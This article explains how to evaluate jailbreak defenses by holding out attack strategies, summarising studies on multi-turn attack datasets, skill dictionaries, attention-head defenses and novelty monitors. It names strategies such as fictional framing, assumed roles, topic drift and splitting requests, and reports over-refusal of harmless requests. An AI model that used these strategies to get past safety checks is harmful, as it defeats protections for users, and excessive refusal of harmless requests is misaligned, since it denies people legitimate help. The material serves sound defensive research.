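Developers often test a defense on a random share of the attacks that they set aside before training. These attacks are new texts, but nearly all use strategies the defense was trained on. To test the defense on an unfamiliar strategy, developers label every attack by strategy, train on all but one strategy, and test on the one they left out. They repeat this for each strategy, training a new copy of the defense each time.

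Suppose a developer has 5,000 attacks and uses 1,000 of them for testing. This invented table shows how many succeed when the defense has trained on all four strategies, and how many succeed when it has trained without the strategy in that row:

| Strategy | Test attacks | Successes, random split | Successes, strategy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 600 | 12 (2%) | 60 (10%) |
| Assumed role | 250 | 5 (2%) | 20 (8%) |
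| Topic drift | 100 | 4 (4%) | 45 (45%) |
| Splitting | 50 | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 26 (2.6%) | 160 (16%) |

A defense that was never trained on split requests lets 70% of them through, but the attack success rate under a random train-test split is only 2.6%. The random split hides this weakness mainly because its training data includes split requests, and partly because they make up only 5% of the test. Weighting all four strategies equally would raise the random-split figure only to 4.5%, whereas the same average is 33% when each strategy is tested on a defense trained without it.

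The 70% result indicates how badly the defense might do against a strategy that nobody has collected yet, so the developer should report all four results and not just their average. It does not predict how often splitting will work against the product, because the developer would still release the version trained on all four strategies.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a detector built from BERT, a small language model. When the data was split at random, the detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. When the researchers left one type of jailbreak out of training at a time, it missed 4% of role-play prompts and 8% of ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral choice. For three types that claim special privileges, it missed 0%, 0% and 4%. Hawkins and colleagues explain that each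 of these three had similar types in the training data, while ethical appeals were the most distinct.

The gap is modest, but the test may understate it. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned most of the type labels, so when role play was supposed to be excluded from the training data, for example, some role-play prompts may have remained.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks in the left-out family on average, with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, and the detector may have learned to recognize that goal. Jailbreaks have many goals, so detecting unfamiliar ones is harder.

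Intents therefore need to be chosen as carefully as strategies. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, describes a published attack set in which every prompt contained the same harmful request and only the added text varied. A detector could score well on that set just by recognizing that request. *Beyond AUROC* rebuilt the set with 850 different requests to rule this out.

### Training on one attacker's conversations

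Several defenses against multi-turn attacks each learn from a single attacker. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists SafeMTData, XGuard-Train and Red Queen Guard among them. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to make XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. They replaced the harmful replies with refusals in conversations where the attack had succeeded.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both since superseded, on ordinary chat data alone or with one of the two attack datasets added. These are the success rates of X-Teaming and ActorAttack against each version, in percent:

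| Training data | Llama, X-Teaming | Llama, ActorAttack | Qwen, X-Teaming | Qwen, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat data only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| With SafeMTData (from ActorAttack) | 49.1 | 8.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| With XGuard-Train (from X-Teaming) | 22.6 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 |

Each dataset protects best against the attacker that produced it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that SafeMTData is too closely fitted to ActorAttack, and XGuard-Train appears from the table to have a milder form of the same problem. On Llama, XGuard-Train more than halved ActorAttack's success rate, but on Qwen it lowered the rate by only three percentage points. With a larger budget of 50 plans per intent, X-Teaming still succeeded 52.2% of the time against the Llama model trained on X-Teaming's attacks.

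X-Teaming also tested XGuard-Train against ActorAttack, the only other multi-turn attacker it used. Training on the dataset made almost no difference against adversarial single messages from the WildGuard benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 23.7% on Llama and rose from 27.3% to 28.8% on Qwen.

Testing with only one attacker can also mislead a developer choosing between defenses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defenses with a genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts, and with a language-model attacker. The genetic search succeeded in 3% of attempts against a guard model and 75% against a prompt that primes the target to refuse. The language model succeeded in 19% against the guard and 7% against the priming prompt, so the better defense depended on the attacker. The genetic search did worse against the guard even though it tried a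 median of 720 candidates per request, thirty times as many as the language model.

### Adversarial Déjà Vu

When a held-out test reveals a weakness, the developer still has to decide what to train on. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from older ones. A skill is a single technique within an attack, such as giving the request an academic pretext. If they are right, a model trained on many combinations of known skills should also resist attacks that nobody has written yet.

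To find the skills, they examined 32 attack papers from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills. There was a great deal of repetition, which they removed with dictionary learning. This method looks for a small set of elements that can approximate every skill as a weighted sum:

skill ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

The d's are the dictionary elements, and for any one skill nearly all the weights w are zero. The resulting dictionary had about 397 elements, each with a name and description written by a language model. Song and colleagues later used it to count strategies.

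Dabas and colleagues tested the hypothesis by splitting attacks by date. They built the dictionary from attacks published before August 15, 2024, and tried to reconstruct the skills in later attacks. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a later skill needed only about five to seven elements on average. A score for how well the elements explained later skills rose as the dictionary drew on more attacks, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. The team interprets this plateau as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

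The dictionary's flexibility weakens the evidence from a good reconstruction. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five of its 397 elements, and the weights can vary too. A useful control would be to reconstruct techniques from ordinary advertising or teaching with the same dictionary. If these scored nearly as high, the elements would describe persuasive writing in general, and the match with later jailbreaks would be less remarkable.

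The plateau may also have more to do with how researchers find attacks than with how many attacks exist. People who write attack papers read each other's work and often generate attacks with similar language models, so their papers could become repetitive while many other strategies remain unexplored. A collapsed attacker also produces a plateau because it repeats a few strategies and leaves the rest unexplored.

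The hypothesis also leads to a training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). It rewrites a harmful request by combining several elements, such as a request for code and an appeal to authority, and trains the model to resist the result. Dabas and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B this way and report that ASCoT substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) low. The ASCoT model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar over-refusal rate. Newer models have since replaced all three.

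The multi-turn result is encouraging because ASCoT's training example combines elements within a single request. The model may have learned to judge the purpose of a request regardless of how the attacker arrives at it. A less favorable explanation is that multi-turn attacks often end with a message that contains familiar elements, such as a fictional frame, and the model refuses at that point. Testing attacks that split a request into innocent parts would help distinguish these explanations, since those attacks may never include a message with familiar elements.

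Dabas and colleagues also conclude that covering more skills, not only adding more data, is key to resisting new attacks. Arithmetic supports this. Thirty skills can form only 435 different pairs, no matter how many examples the developer writes, while 397 skills can form 78,606. Suppose a new attack uses five skills drawn at random. If training covered half of all skills, the chance that it included all five is 3%. If training covered 90%, the chance is 59%.

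A model that refused whenever it recognized one of the five elements would stop 97% of such attacks, even if its training covered only half of all elements. But it would be useless, because most elements are harmless by themselves. People ask for code and write fiction all the time. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* also reports that resisting sophisticated, multi-step attacks requires training on combinations of more elements.

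### A shorter list of operations

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a defense on a similar idea with a much shorter list. They analyzed 13 jailbreak techniques and derived 21 "meta-operations", which are basic ways to hide a harmful request, such as replacing words or translating the text. They trained models to identify the operations in a prompt and work out its real request before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models further, with a bonus for proposing operations that weren't on the list.

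In tests of one defense, three of the attacks used listed operations and four did not. With the defense, the four unseen attacks succeeded about 2% to 6% of the time, compared with 45% to 94% without it. The tests used three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all of which now have successors.

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues took the training operations from two or three randomly chosen attacks out of five and tested on the rest. How well the defense generalized depended on which attacks it had trained on. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which hide a request inside another scenario or map it onto other content, worked especially well, and Pu and colleagues point out that one of the unseen attacks has a similar structure. Training on PAIR and FlipAttack, which adds noise to the text, helped less. An attack left out of training can evidently still closely resemble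 one that was included. All the attacks were single prompts, and Pu and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Training on plain harmful requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the need for varied training attacks. Its defense leaves the model's weights unchanged. It learns to select a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and to amplify or weaken each one depending on the prompt.

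They used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples for training, then tested the defense on nine kinds of attack against five older open models. To see how much the type of harmful example matters, they trained separate versions on plain harmful requests, on jailbreaks written by people, and on attacks from GCG, a program that uses the model's gradients to find strings of text that weaken its refusals. These are the averages, in percent:

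| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless requests that sound harmful, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG attacks | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| Five of each | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Training on plain requests, which contain no attack strategy, worked about as well as training on all three kinds. The 0.14-point difference is too small to mean anything. These models had already learned to refuse many harmful requests, and the training probably strengthens that tendency to refuse without teaching anything about particular attacks.

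However, only two of the nine kinds of attack, the human-written jailbreaks and PAIR's prompts, use the sort of strategies that conversational attackers use. Of the rest, six rely on automatically optimized strings of text and one consists of plain harmful requests. Even without a defense, the models rejected about 71% of the test attacks. The version trained on plain requests rejected about 94% of both the human-written jailbreaks and PAIR's prompts, though on one model it rejected only 85% of the human-written ones.

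Obidov and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which GCG and PAIR worked directly against the defended model. The version trained on plain requests rejected 85.23% of these attacks on average, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary versions of GCG and PAIR. Adapting to the defense therefore nearly tripled the success rate, from 5.3% to 14.8%, but this was still far below the success rate of about 41% for adaptive attacks on a model with no defense.

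Each attack was a single message. Conversational attackers often avoid stating the harmful request openly, but AttentionSwitch learned from requests that were stated openly. Its results therefore don't show that a developer can leave varied multi-turn attacks out of training.

### When a strategy is really held out

In the invented table, leaving fictional framing out of the training data raised its success rate only to 10%. That may be because the data still included examples of assumed roles, and both strategies depend on the model going along with a pretense. If the developer had left out both, fictional framing might have succeeded half the time. Developers should therefore leave out related strategies together.

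*Adversarial Déjà Vu* mainly tests defenses on attacks published after a cutoff date, but if later attacks are combinations of earlier skills, these aren't new strategies in a strict sense. The better that hypothesis holds, the less the test shows about defending against a strategy made of unfamiliar elements. The split by date is still useful because it matches the situation of a developer who trains a model today and has to defend it against attacks published next month.

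To test a defense on unfamiliar elements, a developer could choose 40 of the 397, remove every training example that contains any of them, and test on attacks that depend on them. If each example used six elements at random, this would remove 47% of the examples. The developer would then have to compare the results with those from training on a random sample of the same size, because the effect of having less data could otherwise be mistaken for a failure to generalize.

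In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test whether an attack method differs from the known ones. They take the target's internal vector representation of each prompt and calculate how unusual it would be for each known method. Their monitor, Persist-3, averages these scores over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if even the closest known method fits poorly three times in a row.

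The Persist-3 monitor detected 45.8% of unseen sources, where a source is an attack method applied to a particular target. Another version that considers the whole prompt history detected 64.8%. The undetected sources may have closely resembled known ones, or the monitor may have missed real differences. A developer could run a similar check before claiming that a test strategy is new. The test prompts would need the same intents as the known attacks, because a change of topic could also make them look unusual.

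Qian and colleagues also added their monitors to two existing detectors. One was MTK, which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes as using harmless prompts and known harmful ones but no jailbreaks, much like AttentionSwitch's training on plain requests. With the monitors added, the two detectors caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Evidently, a detector trained without jailbreaks can still miss new kinds.

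### Counting refusals of harmless requests

As with PIGuard, a defense that lowers the attack success rate can also make a model less usable. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, models given ordinary safety fine-tuning on 30 examples rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost the same as AttentionSwitch. But they answered only 24.64% of ordinary requests, compared with 97.68% for AttentionSwitch.

The trade-off can also be gradual. When Obidov and colleagues increased AttentionSwitch's training from 30 examples to 120, it rejected 99.05% of attacks instead of 96.58%. It also refused 13.04% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to shoot a goal in football, instead of 10.08%. In a product that received 1,000 attacks and 50,000 such harmless requests, the version trained on 120 examples would stop about 25 more attacks and refuse about 1,480 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile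 depends on how much damage those 25 attacks could do.

A defense can make a model more resistant to attacks without making it refuse more often. The defense by Pu and colleagues lowered the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, from 11.89% to 6.89% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.14% to 8.15% on Qwen 2.5 7B. STAIR, a rival defense, had a refusal rate of about 6% on both models but let through 31% to 53% of the unseen attacks.

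For XGuard-Train, Rahman and colleagues report only a single error score on XSTest, the source of the football example, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the model refused. That number matters because training on thousands of mid-conversation refusals could make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests in any long conversation.

XSTest and OR-Bench consist of single requests, so they can't detect that problem. A test of a conversational defense needs harmless conversations that use the same strategies as the attacks. For example, a novelist might develop a crime plot over ten messages, a nurse might mention her job before asking about overdoses, or a student's questions might drift from history to chemistry. The developer could then report, for each held-out strategy, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless conversations that the model refuses.
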